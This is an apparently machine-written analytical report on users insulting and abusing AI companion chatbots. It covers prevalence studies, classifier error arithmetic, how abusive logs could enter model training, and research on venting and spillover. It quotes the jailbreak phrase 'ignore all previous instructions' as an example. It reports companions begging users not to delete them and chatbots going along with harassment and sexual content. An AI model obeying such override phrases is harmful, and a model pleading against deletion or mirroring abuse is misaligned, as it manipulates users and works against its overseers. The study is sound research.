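# Abuse of AI companions: what it does to users and to the models trained on the logs

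## What abuse of an AI companion is and why it raises two questions

Abuse of AI companions is the insulting, threatening or degrading of chatbots that serve people as friends, partners or confidants. It came to wide notice in January 2022 through Replika, a smartphone app in which people create a chatbot and can pay to change its status from "friend" to "romantic partner". Bardhan (2022), in *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them*, a story for Futurism, described users who berated their chatbots and posted the exchanges on Reddit. One man said he berated his chatbot every time it tried to speak up, and kept this up for hours. Another routinely insulted his chatbot one day and apologized the next. A third user threatened to uninstall the app, and the chatbot begged them not to. Taylor (2022), in *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging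 about it*, a story for Fortune published the next day, described a user who pretended to hit his chatbot and pull its hair, then came back to beg its forgiveness.

The stories document posts and quote a few users, but they don't count how many people abuse their chatbots. The Replika forum may understate the behaviour, because moderators delete the worst material and people who abuse a chatbot in private have no need to tell anyone. It may also exaggerate the behaviour, because people post what will get a reaction. Bardhan noted that most of the conversations people shared were affectionate. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gathers several articles under one entry, but Taylor and others credit Futurism with the original report, so the amount of coverage adds less evidence than it seems to. The reports establish that some people abuse their chatbots and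 that a few do so repeatedly.

Commentators immediately made two opposite predictions. In Jezebel's *People Are Creating Sexbot Girlfriends and Treating Them as Punching Bags* (2022), the AI ethicist Olivia Gambelin argued that acting out abuse normalises it and forms a habit, whether the target is a bot or a person. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, suggested in the same article that a safe place to take out anger or play out dark fantasies might do good, because users would then not act that way in life. Taylor, who knew of no study that could decide between the two views, quoted a Reddit user who held both.

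Gambelin predicts spillover, a change in how someone treats or judges people that comes from how they dealt with an AI. Kuyda's prediction combines two claims that need separate evidence. The catharsis hypothesis is that expressing anger at a harmless target lowers later aggression. Substitution means that abuse of an AI takes the place of abuse that a person would otherwise have suffered. A user might calm down after shouting at a chatbot, but this isn't substitution if they were never going to shout at a person. In *Virtually Inhumane*, the philosopher Megan Fritts (2022) allowed that users might take out on a chatbot frustration otherwise meant for a partner or relative. She also worried that people with no leaning towards cruelty might try it out on something they believe they cannot harm, in which case the abuse would not replace abuse of a person.

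### Companions and abuse

In this report, an AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. It usually has a name, a persona and a memory of the user. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes users choosing a personality, paying perhaps $10 to $20 a month for more control over looks and voice, and, in some apps, writing a backstory that gives the companion "memories". More than half a billion people had downloaded such products by May 2025.

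Recent state laws define AI companions in a similar way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotion. New York's law of the same year also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to start conversations unprompted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, this makes California's definition slightly broader. Because the definition above includes the words "that a person uses", a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion if somebody confides in it every night, even if its maker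 doesn't call it one.

Abuse of an AI companion means insulting, threatening, degrading, coercing or sexually harassing it. The term describes the user's behavior and does not imply that the companion suffers, which is a separate dispute.

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), a study of conversations with three chatbots, offers a careful scheme for labelling such messages. Annotators rated each message on a scale from +1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) and −1 (impolite but still conversational) to −2 (insulting or aggressive) and −3 (overt incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination). They also recorded the target (the chatbot, another individual or a group) and the type, such as sexual harassment, racism or an attack on intelligence. The target matters because a racist joke about a third party, typed to a companion, may be vile but is not aimed at the companion.

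Even trained readers sometimes disagree about how to classify a message. "Are you stupid", for example, can be an insult or a question. The eight annotators, all gender studies students, agreed fairly well on whether a message was abusive, scoring 0.69 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much less on whether the abuse was explicit or implied, scoring 0.26.

### What looks like abuse in a log

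A log is the stored record of a conversation, including both sides' messages and data such as time, account and ratings. Several kinds of behaviour that are harmless, or at least different from abuse, produce nearly the same words in a log as abuse does.

Fictional role-play is the hardest case to separate from abuse, because all violence against a chatbot is pretend. Caroline Sinder, a researcher on AI and abuse, told Jezebel that there is a significant difference between cybersex and using a bot solely to practise abusive language and fantasies. One usable test is whether the user has set up a fiction and is addressing a character in it, or is addressing the companion itself. When a user and a companion have spent an hour on a story about a jailer and a prisoner, the jailer's threats belong to the story. When the same user tells the companion, as the partner he talks to every day, that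 it is worthless, he is addressing the companion. The companion's willingness to play along is weak evidence, since Replika's maker designed it to be "always on your side". The man who pulled his chatbot's hair and then begged forgiveness seems to have been acting within the relationship rather than playing out a scene, though a reader who saw only the hair-pulling could not tell.

People also test chatbots to find out what they are. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, analysed conversations with Jabberwacky, a program that had won a 2005 contest for human-like chat. They found users who were rude to it but also kept trying to establish who was human and to test its abilities. The modern version is the jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model break its rules. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in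 *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, count jailbreaks as a coercive form of mistreatment. This report treats them as tests, unless the user also abuses the companion itself. Two patterns help identify them. Jailbreaks cluster in a conversation's opening message, while insults and threats build up as it goes on. Many jailbreaks are also copies. Of 6,403 messages that Zeng and colleagues' word patterns flagged as jailbreaks, only 2,199 were distinct texts.

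A burst of frustration can include a real insult, but much frustration does not. Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that simple keyword filters wrongly flag users who are annoyed or who swear for emphasis, and their annotators disagreed about how to label "wtf". A real insult made in frustration differs from habitual abuse in degree and repetition, and detecting repetition requires records that link one person's conversations over weeks. The public collection that Zeng and colleagues used has no user identifiers, so researchers cannot tell from it whether a hundred insults came from a hundred people or from one.

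Hostile messages can also be a form of rehearsal. A woman who has left a violent partner might ask her companion to play him so that she can say what she never dared to say. Her messages could be furious, threatening and obscene, but she would be aiming them at him through the companion, perhaps for a good reason. The evidence for this would be in the message where she set up the exercise or in the companion's backstory, possibly far from the angry lines. Common labelling methods would miss it. Cercas Curry and colleagues showed annotators only the message, the reply before it and one earlier turn from each side. In Zeng and colleagues' data, each automatic moderation label is based on a single message.

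### Why people treat a chatbot socially at all

The standard explanation for why people insult software, or apologise to it the next day, is the "computers are social actors" (CASA) account of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in 1996 that people automatically apply social rules to computers. In their best-known experiment, a computer tutored people, tested them and then praised its own performance. Participants rated it higher when they answered on that same machine than when they answered on paper or on another machine across the room, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. They denied having been polite. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts related experiments in which people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured it when it was on their "team". These experiments were mostly single sessions with simple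 machines that kept no memory of the user. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* adds that a computer behaving socially was a novelty in the 1990s, even to people who used one daily for e-mail and word processing. Companions are no longer novel, but they supply far more social cues than a tutoring program did. De Angeli and Brahnam's rude users also suggest that the account needs amending, because people may treat a talking machine as something between an object and a person. That would explain why people find a companion worth insulting but also feel safe insulting it.

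### How a conversation can end up in a model

In an invented case, Daniel tells his AI companion, Mia, about a bad day at work, and it gets his manager's name wrong. He writes that Mia is useless and that he is going to delete the app. Mia replies with an apology and a plea to stay. Daniel presses the thumbs-up button under that reply and keeps typing for twenty minutes.

The app sends each message to the company's servers, where a model generates the reply, and the company may store the whole exchange. The log would then contain the words, the times, Daniel's account number and his thumbs-up. A companion's memory differs from both this log and training. If the app saves the manager's name and inserts it into the model's input next week, Mia appears to remember it, but the model itself has not changed, whereas training does change the model.

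Outsiders seldom see how companion companies handle these records. Kuyda told Jezebel that Replika's logs were encrypted and anonymous, but did not comment on whether researchers or other people read them. In its privacy review *Replika*, the Mozilla Foundation judged that the company probably did not share intimate chats, but warned that data about time spent in the app might reach firms such as Facebook or Google. Stored logs are easier to examine in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of a million conversations from which Zeng and colleagues drew their English sample. Each record lists the model, the language, moderation scores for every message and a marker for the removal of personal details.

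Next, someone decides which logs enter the training corpus, the text a model learns from. A toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for insults, threats, hate or sexual content, would probably give Daniel's outburst a high score. The company could then discard the conversation, keep it whole, or cut only the outburst, which would leave a log in which the companion pleads for no visible reason.

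What the model takes from the text depends on the kind of training:

- **Pretraining** is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. For a text made of pieces x₁, x₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to make the sum −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) as small as possible, which means giving a high probability to each piece given everything before it. Daniel's insult and Mia's plea both count as text to predict.
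- **Fine-tuning** is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shape how the model behaves. Developers can apply the same formula but leave the user's messages out of the sum, a technique called loss masking. The model still reads the insult, but it practises only the reply.
- **Preference training** rewards replies that users or raters favour, or that keep users engaged. Suppose the system could have answered Daniel with "Hey, you shouldn't treat me like that", which Kuyda gave Jezebel as an example of how Replika pushes back. His thumbs-up and his further twenty minutes would count in favour of pleading instead.

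A conversation can also end up in training data without the company's involvement. If Daniel copies the exchange into a Reddit post, developers may collect it along with other public web text for pretraining. Deleting the log from the company's servers would not remove that copy.

### The two questions

The commentators of 2022 argued almost entirely about Daniel and whether berating Mia changes how he thinks of and treats other people. The answer affects whether the companion should plead with him, change the subject, object or end the conversation. It also affects whether the company should warn him or limit his account. A company that guesses wrong could either help him practise cruelty or take away an outlet that kept him from mistreating someone else.

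The other question is how Daniel's log affects a later model trained on it, which may learn how to insult or how to take insults. This question came up in 2022 mainly as a joke, when a Reddit user quoted by Bardhan wondered what future AIs would think when they found the old chat histories. The effects on the user and the model can differ. Abuse might teach a model to beg without changing Daniel, or it might make him coarser even if a filter keeps every word out of training. The company has to decide whether to keep the log and for how long, who may read it, whether to sell it, and which messages, if any, to train a model on. It can't wait for psychologists to agree on how the abuse affects Daniel, because the log already exists when he closes the app.

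## Measuring how common the abuse is and who commits it

Published figures for how often people abuse chatbots run from a fifth of one percent to more than half. Most of that spread comes from four choices a researcher makes: which unit to count, what to call abuse, how to detect it, and whose conversations to examine. None of the figures comes from a representative sample of AI companion users, because companies don't release their customers' conversations, as Lima and Morisseau (2025) complained in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*

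### Messages, conversations or users

The same rate of abusive messages can come from many users or from a few. Suppose that 0.5% of the messages users send on a platform are abusive, and that each user sends 200 messages a year, in 20 conversations of ten. If abuse falls on messages at random, 4.9% of conversations contain some and 63% of users commit some during the year. If instead 2% of users commit all of it, in a quarter of their messages, the message rate is still 0.5%. The logs used to train a model would contain the same number of abusive messages in both cases, but any effect on people would probably differ a great deal.

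A study published by the analytics company Searchable in November 2026 measured abuse of chatbots both by the share of users who commit it and by the share of their words that are derogatory. In the wording quoted by NEWStalk 870's *Are You Mean To Your AI Chatbot?* (2026), 33% of American chatbot users had "sworn at or insulted" at least one of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude within the past year. Derogatory words made up 0.19% of the words users typed or spoke to these chatbots (19.1 of every 10,000).

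The study seems to be an analysis of logs, though press reports often call it a survey. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the researchers examined 8 million messages that users had voluntarily shared, covering September 2025 to September 2026. The advantage of using logs is that the count doesn't depend on what people remember or admit. The same report describes a third of users as insulting chatbots "regularly", but the quoted wording doesn't support this, because a single outburst in twelve months would be enough to include someone in the 33%.

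### What counts as abuse

Searchable's measure is the number of swear words and slurs, so it probably takes in a good deal of plain frustration. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, gives the triggers: 52% of the hostile messages followed a chatbot's failure to follow instructions, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Someone who swears at ChatGPT over a broken spreadsheet formula is doing something different from the man who berated his Replika for hours, and a word count cannot separate them. (The second-hand accounts also disagree in places. 葉 reports that users who were insulting got their problem solved 24% of the time, whereas 24 Канал quotes Searchable's own staff giving 31%.)

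Human judges can apply a finer definition, but they still have to choose a cutoff. Cercas Curry and colleagues counted the three negative grades of their five-point scale as abuse, which made 20.4% of their 20,710 ratings abusive. The mildest of those grades, for impoliteness, accounts for 30% of explicit abuse and 71% of implied abuse. Without it, the share of abusive ratings would fall to roughly 13%. If a message counts as abusive whenever at least one annotator rates it that way, 27% of messages are abusive.

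The type of abuse also varies with the setting. Of the abuse that Cercas Curry and colleagues found, 92% targeted the chatbot itself, about 40% was sexual harassment, 19% was sexist and 12% attacked the chatbot's intelligence. In a comparison set of tweets, only 47% of the abusive messages targeted the recipient. A definition built for social media, where hatred of groups is common, would therefore fit companions badly.

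### Surveys, human readers and classifiers

Surveys are cheap and can reach people whose logs researchers will never see, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a survey by Bitkom, a German IT industry association, 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had insulted their AI bot, as reported in heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. In another, by the customer-service company Tidio, most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. Swearing at a chatbot is a broader category than insulting it, and the two surveys drew on different people, so the results can both be right. Surveys can also measure attitudes. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports that 27% of 2,000 Americans agreed it was fine to be rude to AI or shout at it, but that figure doesn't show how many people do so.

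Human readers can take context into account, but they are slow, so a platform with millions of messages a day will use a classifier. A classifier's errors can badly distort a count even when its accuracy sounds high. Suppose a platform handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 3%, or 30,000, are abusive, and its classifier catches 90% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The classifier catches 27,000 abusive messages and misses 3,000, but it also flags 19,400 messages that are not abusive, so only 58% of its flags are right.

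In general, if p is the true share of abusive messages, r the share of them that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). With r at 90% and f at 2%, the result depends almost entirely on how common the abuse is:

| Abusive messages per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
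|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (0.3%) | 2,700 | 19,940 | 12% |
| 30,000 (3%) | 27,000 | 19,400 | 58% |
| 200,000 (20%) | 180,000 | 16,000 | 92% |

A good result on a test collection is therefore a poor guide to performance on a live platform. Researchers often judge classifiers by F1, a score that combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of the abuse it catches. The imaginary classifier would score 0.91 on a collection in which a fifth of the messages are abusive. Every system Cercas Curry and colleagues tested in 2021 scored below 0.90. On the platform with 3% abuse, the imaginary classifier would score 0.71.

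A platform that counted every flagged message as abuse would report a rate of 4.6% when the true rate was 3%. It can correct this if it knows r, the share of abusive messages its classifier flags, and f, the share of other messages it flags by mistake. The true rate is the flagged share minus f, divided by r minus f, which here is (4.64% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 3%. The platform has to measure r and f on its own messages, by having people read random samples of flagged and unflagged messages. A vendor's test results can't replace these measurements, because a companion app full of violent role-play will produce more false flags than a collection of Wikipedia comments.

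The adjustment corrects the total but doesn't make individual flags more reliable. If false flags fell at random, a user who sent 200 harmless messages would have a 98% chance of receiving at least one. A company that treated any flag as proof of abuse would label nearly all its customers abusive. In practice, false flags probably cluster on people who write dark fiction or swear for emphasis, so someone needs to read the messages before the company concludes anything about a user, even one flagged repeatedly. The same errors will matter when the company filters logs for training.

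### Whose conversations

In De Angeli and Brahnam's early analysis of the chatbot Jabberwacky, 10% of the word stems (words stripped of their endings) were abusive, and about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, a preliminary study of chatbot conversations by De Angeli and Carpenter, had already suggested that abuse was pervasive and that users might insult the machine to distinguish themselves from it. The Jabberwacky rate is about fifty times Searchable's rate for derogatory words. But stems and running words are different units, and the two studies may have used different lists of bad words, so the gap doesn't show that abuse has fallen fiftyfold. Users' purposes also differ, since people visited Jabberwacky out of curiosity and most people now open ChatGPT to get something done.

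The ConvAbuse data show a less visible way that sampling can affect measured rates of abuse. Two of the three sources were Alana, a voice chatbot that a university team entered in a 2018 Amazon competition, and a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a therapist. For both, the researchers oversampled conversations containing words from lists of profanity and hate speech, because abuse is otherwise too rare to study efficiently. Abuse was indicated in 27.2% of the ratings for Alana and 21.2% for ELIZA. The third source, CarbonBot, was a Facebook Messenger chatbot for persuading users to offset their flights. It had few conversations, so the researchers labelled all of them, and 6.7% of the ratings indicated abuse.

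Cercas Curry and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling, which must explain much of it. CarbonBot also differed in having no gender, serving a narrow purpose, and telling users that it was recording them for research, all of which could have kept people civil. Of the three figures, only the 6.7% estimates how common abuse was on the system it came from, and that system was nothing like a companion.

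Surveys of the general public have the opposite weakness, since they include few companion users. About half of US adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Only 4% use them for companionship, according to Search Engine Journal, citing Pew's figures. A survey of 1,000 adults would therefore reach about 40 such people. If eight of them admitted to abusing their companion, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 32% from sampling error alone.

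A better design would sample people and follow all their conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* comes close to this for a general assistant. Its panel of 73,852 Americans agreed to share a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers have analysed 3.4 million of those conversations. Such data link each message to a person, so researchers could use them to calculate a rate of abuse per user. But the panel members volunteered, and people who often abuse a chatbot may be less willing to sign up.

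### Evidence from companion forums

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to AI companions. The researchers gathered more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that users of Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A vision model turned the images into text, with about 90% accuracy in a check of 200 screenshots. OpenAI's moderation tool then scored the text from 0 to 1 in several categories. In 26.78% of the dialogues, some of the text scored above 0.5 for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm.

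This figure counts the chatbot's messages as well as the user's, and an affectionate sex scene or a user's confession of suicidal thoughts can cross the threshold. It therefore doesn't measure the share of conversations in which users abuse a companion. Chu and colleagues call content above the 0.5 threshold "extremely harmful", but they also describe the scores as calibrated probabilities. On that reading, a harassment score of 0.6 means that the text is somewhat more likely than not to be harassment, but gives little indication of how severe it is. A cut-off of 0.3 or 0.8 would have produced a different headline figure from the same screenshots.

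To see who starts the harmful talk, the researchers also identified the turn at which each side first crossed the threshold. In the first turn, users had more of these first crossings than chatbots in every category (827 to 679 for harassment, 674 to 383 for sexual content and 662 to 623 for violence). In the second, third and fourth turns, chatbots had more in all three categories. Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue and that chatbots react.

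Their counts support a weaker version of this. The first-turn difference for violence is small, and across all four turns the chatbots had more first crossings for harassment than the users did, 2,339 to 1,947. The first turn is also only the first one shown in the screenshot, so a user who crops out earlier messages can appear to have started a quarrel that the chatbot provoked, or to be the victim of one they provoked themselves.

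There is firmer evidence that chatbots mirror users' harassment and sexual content. For each additional point in a user's harassment score, the score of the chatbot's next message tended to be 0.116 points higher. For sexual content, the figure was 0.209. Both effects are statistically clear but modest. Chu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to classify the chatbots' replies to high-scoring messages. By its classification, the chatbots played along with about 45% of the harassment and 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent messages, and seldom refused. These shares are rough, because GPT-4.1 agreed with human readers on only 61% of a sample of 100 replies.

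The larger problem is that people chose what to post. The typical screenshot shows about five turns of a conversation that may have had hundreds. Posts with harmful content often drew applause, and humour was the most common theme in the replies, which gives users a reason to provoke a chatbot and share the result. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges. Users' sexual and violent language rose from early 2023, but the Character.AI forum had surged in late 2022, so the rise may reflect new people and new apps more than a change in individual behaviour. The study is good evidence that there are many cases of companion abuse and that the products of 2022 and 2023 tended to go along with it, but it cannot show how common abuse is in private conversations.

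### Who abuses chatbots

Men report more abuse of AI than women do in every source that compares them, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. In the Bitkom survey, 9% of men and 3% of women had insulted their bot. Searchable found that men used 33% more derogatory language than women, and that people aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24. Talker Research found that 34% of men and 20% of women thought it acceptable to be rude to AI.

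Chu and colleagues describe companion users as disproportionately young men who cope poorly with stress. They inferred this from the other Reddit forums that members of companion forums took part in. The profile covers whole forums, and most of their members may never have insulted a chatbot, so it can't show which users are abusive.

*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) used public tweets to examine whether people who abuse machines also abuse people. The researchers picked 40 Twitter users who had written to Bina48 or Sophia, two humanoid robots with accounts on the site. Half had sent the robot an abusive tweet and half a harmless one. The researchers then read the 50 tweets each user had written closest in time to that message, 25 before and 25 after. Abusive tweets made up 15% of those from the robot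 abusers, compared with 3% of those from the other users.

The difference is large, and a second reader who coded a tenth of the tweets mostly agreed with the first. But the sample is small, and people who abuse a robot in public may not resemble those who abuse a companion in private. The definition of abuse also included "benevolent" sexism, such as patronising praise of women. Because all 50 tweets came from around the same time, Strait and colleagues could not tell whether users were habitually hostile or only temporarily so. They also didn't test whether users became more abusive after insulting the robot, so the result is compatible with spillover but doesn't directly support it.

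Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026), in *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?*, surveyed 289 people online in late 2024, mostly students, with an average age of 23. Participants reported how often they had bullied others and been bullied. They also answered six questions about how they treated chatbots, such as how often they had sent one threatening or rude messages, called it names or made sexually offensive comments to it. Each answer ran from 1 (never) to 5 (always), so totals could range from 6 to 30. The average total was 7.9, so most people answered "never" to nearly everything.

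Pál and colleagues then sorted participants by whether they scored well above average on bullying, on victimization (having suffered bullying), on both or on neither. The 25 people high on both averaged 14.9 on the chatbot scale, the 11 high only on bullying averaged 11.6, the 224 high on neither averaged 7.0, and the 29 high only on victimization averaged 6.7. With only 11 people in the bullying-only group, the gap between the top two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.23), but both clearly scored higher than the group high on neither.

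### Why victimization has two signs

Pál and colleagues also ran a regression and a mediation analysis, and the results seem to contradict each other. In the regression, victimization has a negative coefficient, as if being bullied made people less abusive toward chatbots. In the mediation analysis, victimization is associated with more abuse of chatbots and accounts for the link between social anxiety and such abuse.

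The regression contains an interaction term, which lets the effect of victimization depend on how much a person has bullied others. The coefficient of −0.255 is only part of that effect. For each additional point of victimization, the predicted chatbot score changes by

−0.255 + 0.022 × (bullying score).

Bullying scores ran from 8 to 32. For someone who has never bullied anyone and scores 8, the result is about −0.08, so more victimization goes with slightly less abuse of chatbots. At 11.6 it is zero, and at 20 it is about +0.19. The average bullying score was 12.0, so for a typical participant victimization made almost no difference. (This assumes that the researchers entered raw scores, which fits the group averages.)

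The same arithmetic shows that the model predicts more abuse of chatbots from people who have bullied more, at every possible victimization score. This undercuts their inference that aggressive tendencies are not enough to produce abuse of AI. They based it on finding no significant effect of bullying on its own, but that coefficient, −0.087, applies to a person with a victimization score of zero, and the lowest possible score is 8.

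The mediation analysis multiplies the path from social anxiety to victimization (0.314) by the path from victimization to abuse of chatbots (0.327) to get an indirect effect of 0.103. But 25 of the 54 people in the sample with high victimization scores had also bullied others, compared with 11 of the other 235. Because the analysis leaves out bullying, the path from victimization to abuse includes whatever bullying contributes. That path therefore doesn't show that being a victim leads people to abuse chatbots, and it may largely reflect the victims who were also bullies.

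Neither model shows whether bullying people or abusing chatbots came first. Pál and colleagues used a cross-sectional survey, which questioned each person once, and a mediation analysis of such data assumes an order of events without testing it. Bullies may carry an old habit over to chatbots, people who get used to abusing chatbots may become rougher with other people, or a bad temper may produce both. Some of the association may also come from the questionnaire, because the chatbot questions were adapted from the bullying questions and people who admit to one kind of cruelty are probably more willing to admit to the other. Because most participants used ChatGPT and 79% had never opened Character.AI, a study to separate these explanations would have to recruit companion users and question them repeatedly, to see whether abuse of the companion came before or after a change in how they treated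 people.

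## How abuse could change a user, and what research on venting and violent games suggests

One explanation for the link that Pál and colleagues found between abusing chatbots and bullying people is selection, meaning that hostile people do both and neither behaviour affects the other. In *Emotion Regulation and Aggression*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2025) pooled 171 studies and found that people who handle their emotions in unhelpful ways tend to be more aggressive (a correlation of 0.329, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Someone like that would probably take out a bad day on people and chatbots alike. If selection were the whole explanation, installing the app would not have changed how Daniel, the invented user who told his companion Mia that it was useless, treats the people around him.

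### How the abuse itself could matter

Abusing Mia might change Daniel for the worse in at least three ways. First, practice may make insults come more easily whenever he is frustrated, including by a person. Second, he might become desensitized, meaning that repeated exposure weakens his emotional reactions. Mia's pleading might make him uncomfortable at first but no longer affect him by the fiftieth time, and a person's distress might then move him less too. Third, he might learn that abuse has no consequences. Insulting a partner usually leads to a quarrel or a cold silence, and sometimes ends the relationship, but Mia apologizes and is there again the next morning. If he posts the exchange on a forum and gets applause, he is also rewarded for the abuse.

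Catharsis and substitution instead predict that Daniel would treat people better, either because the outburst left him less angry or because it replaced one he would have directed at a person.

Abuse of an AI may not carry over to people at all, because users keep the two settings apart. Lima and Morisseau cite De Angeli and Brahnam's conclusion that people who insulted the chatbot Jabberwacky knew their words were harmless, and they find little evidence that people repeat in life what they say to an AI. But they add that people now talk to one another through text boxes much like a chatbot's, so it is less clear from the setting which kind of conversation they are in.

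Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same person. Suppose Daniel abuses Mia 100 times in a year, that 10 of those outbursts replace outbursts at people, and that the habit he forms adds 6 new outbursts at people. He then abuses people 4 fewer times than he otherwise would. In general, the change in outbursts at people is n(a − s), where n is the number of outbursts at the companion, s is the share that replace an outburst at a person, and a is the number of extra outbursts at people that each one adds. If the average change across users is zero, the two effects could be cancelling out, and some users could be getting worse while others improve.

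The relief a user gets from abuse could also make it a habit. Pál and colleagues point out that people tend to repeat whatever eases their tension or restores their sense of control. If shouting at Mia makes Daniel feel better, he has a reason to do it again, and perhaps to try it elsewhere.

### Guingrich and Graziano's argument for practice

In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) describe in detail how the way people treat an AI might spread to the way they treat other people. They take no position on whether AI is conscious, because their argument depends only on how users perceive it.

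The paper begins with the claim that human-like features lead people to see a mind in an AI, often without deciding to. In one experiment it cites, 134 German speakers attributed more mental abilities to a robot with a woman's face than to a text-only chatbot, whether the researchers described the software as simple or as capable of empathy. In another, with 469 participants, indirect tests of whether people treated an AI as having a mind did not match what they said when asked directly. Daniel's insistence that Mia is only software would therefore be weak evidence of how he responds to it.

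They argue that seeing a mind then activates a schema, a mental model that people use to understand and deal with something. The more Daniel's schema for Mia resembles his schema for people, the more he draws on the same expectations and responses with both, and the more likely his treatment of one is to affect his treatment of the other.

Guingrich and Graziano base this step partly on an experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which 184 people played a video game with a partner described as either a human or a computer and then exchanged money with a stranger. People who thought a human had helped them treated the stranger more generously. People who thought a computer had helped them expected less in return from the stranger and gave less. The result supports the idea that schemas matter, but it also makes the argument harder to apply to companions. Their users generally know they are dealing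 with software, and in the experiment, describing the partner as a computer was enough to stop the good behaviour from spreading. Guingrich and Graziano answer that a computer player in a game may bring to mind a pre-programmed opponent, whereas a modern AI may seem closer to a person. That is plausible for a companion with a name and a shared history, but the experiment didn't test it.

Guingrich and Graziano use "relief" for cases where doing something to an AI makes a person do less of it to people, and "practice" for cases where it makes them do more. In their example of practice, a user insults a chatbot that only ever answers positively or neutrally, and after a while starts to lash out at people too. The user in this example both forms a habit and learns that abuse has no consequences. The difference matters to a company because a companion that objects to insults might keep users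 from learning that lesson without keeping them from forming the habit.

They expect abuse to act as practice because of research on catharsis, reports that children's aggressive tone towards voice assistants spread to conversations with family and friends, and a finding that Replika users came to write more like their chatbots. The Replika finding fits their conclusion least well, because if users pick up their companion's style, a gentle companion ought to make an abusive user gentler.

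Guingrich and Graziano also draw too strong a conclusion from a study which found that writing about anger, or writing to the person who caused it, did not relieve the anger. They infer that venting at a chatbot, or bullying it, would only increase aggression towards other people. But a method can fail to reduce anger without increasing it, as the research on venting shows.

### Venting anger on objects

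Michal Luria, a designer of interactive robots, has proposed making machines for people to vent on. As Guingrich and Graziano describe the proposal, people already punch pillows, and an object that reacts as if in pain should give more relief. One of Luria's designs is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it, and shakes harder with each added tool until they all fall out and the user can start again. Luria also suggested a human-like bust that responds to having knives thrown at it, and a ritual in which a child releases bad feelings with a robot duck. By the same reasoning, an AI companion that pleads would be a better outlet than a punching bag. Guingrich and Graziano reply that there is little if any evidence that mistreating an AI makes people kinder to one another.

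The best-known experiment on venting is from *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002). In it, 600 students wrote a short essay on abortion and then got insulting feedback, supposedly from another student, which included the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" A third hit a punching bag while thinking about their critic, whose supposed photograph was on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The rest sat quietly for two minutes. All of them rated their anger and played a reaction-time game in which they could blast the critic with noise. Bushman measured aggression by the loudness and length of the blasts.

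| What the students did | Average anger (possible range 15 to 75) | Average aggression (standardized score) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bag, thinking about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
| Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 |

Students who hit the bag while thinking about their critic were angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly. The differences were modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations on each measure. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen student who hit the bag would be more aggressive than one who sat quietly about 58% of the time. But if catharsis worked, the students who hit the bag would have been less angry and aggressive than the quiet group.

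Bushman described venting as practising how to behave aggressively, but his results don't establish his conclusion that hitting the bag can increase aggression even in people who are thinking about something else. The students who thought about fitness hit the bag more often than those who thought about their critic (an average of 128 times versus 112), but the difference in aggression between them and the quiet group was not statistically significant. No group thought about the critic without hitting anything, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the punching and how much from dwelling on the insult.

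A later review gives more reason to doubt that venting usually makes people angrier or more aggressive. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative value means less anger, hostility or aggression. Activities that calm the body, such as slow breathing and meditation, had an average effect of −0.63. Activities that increase arousal averaged −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

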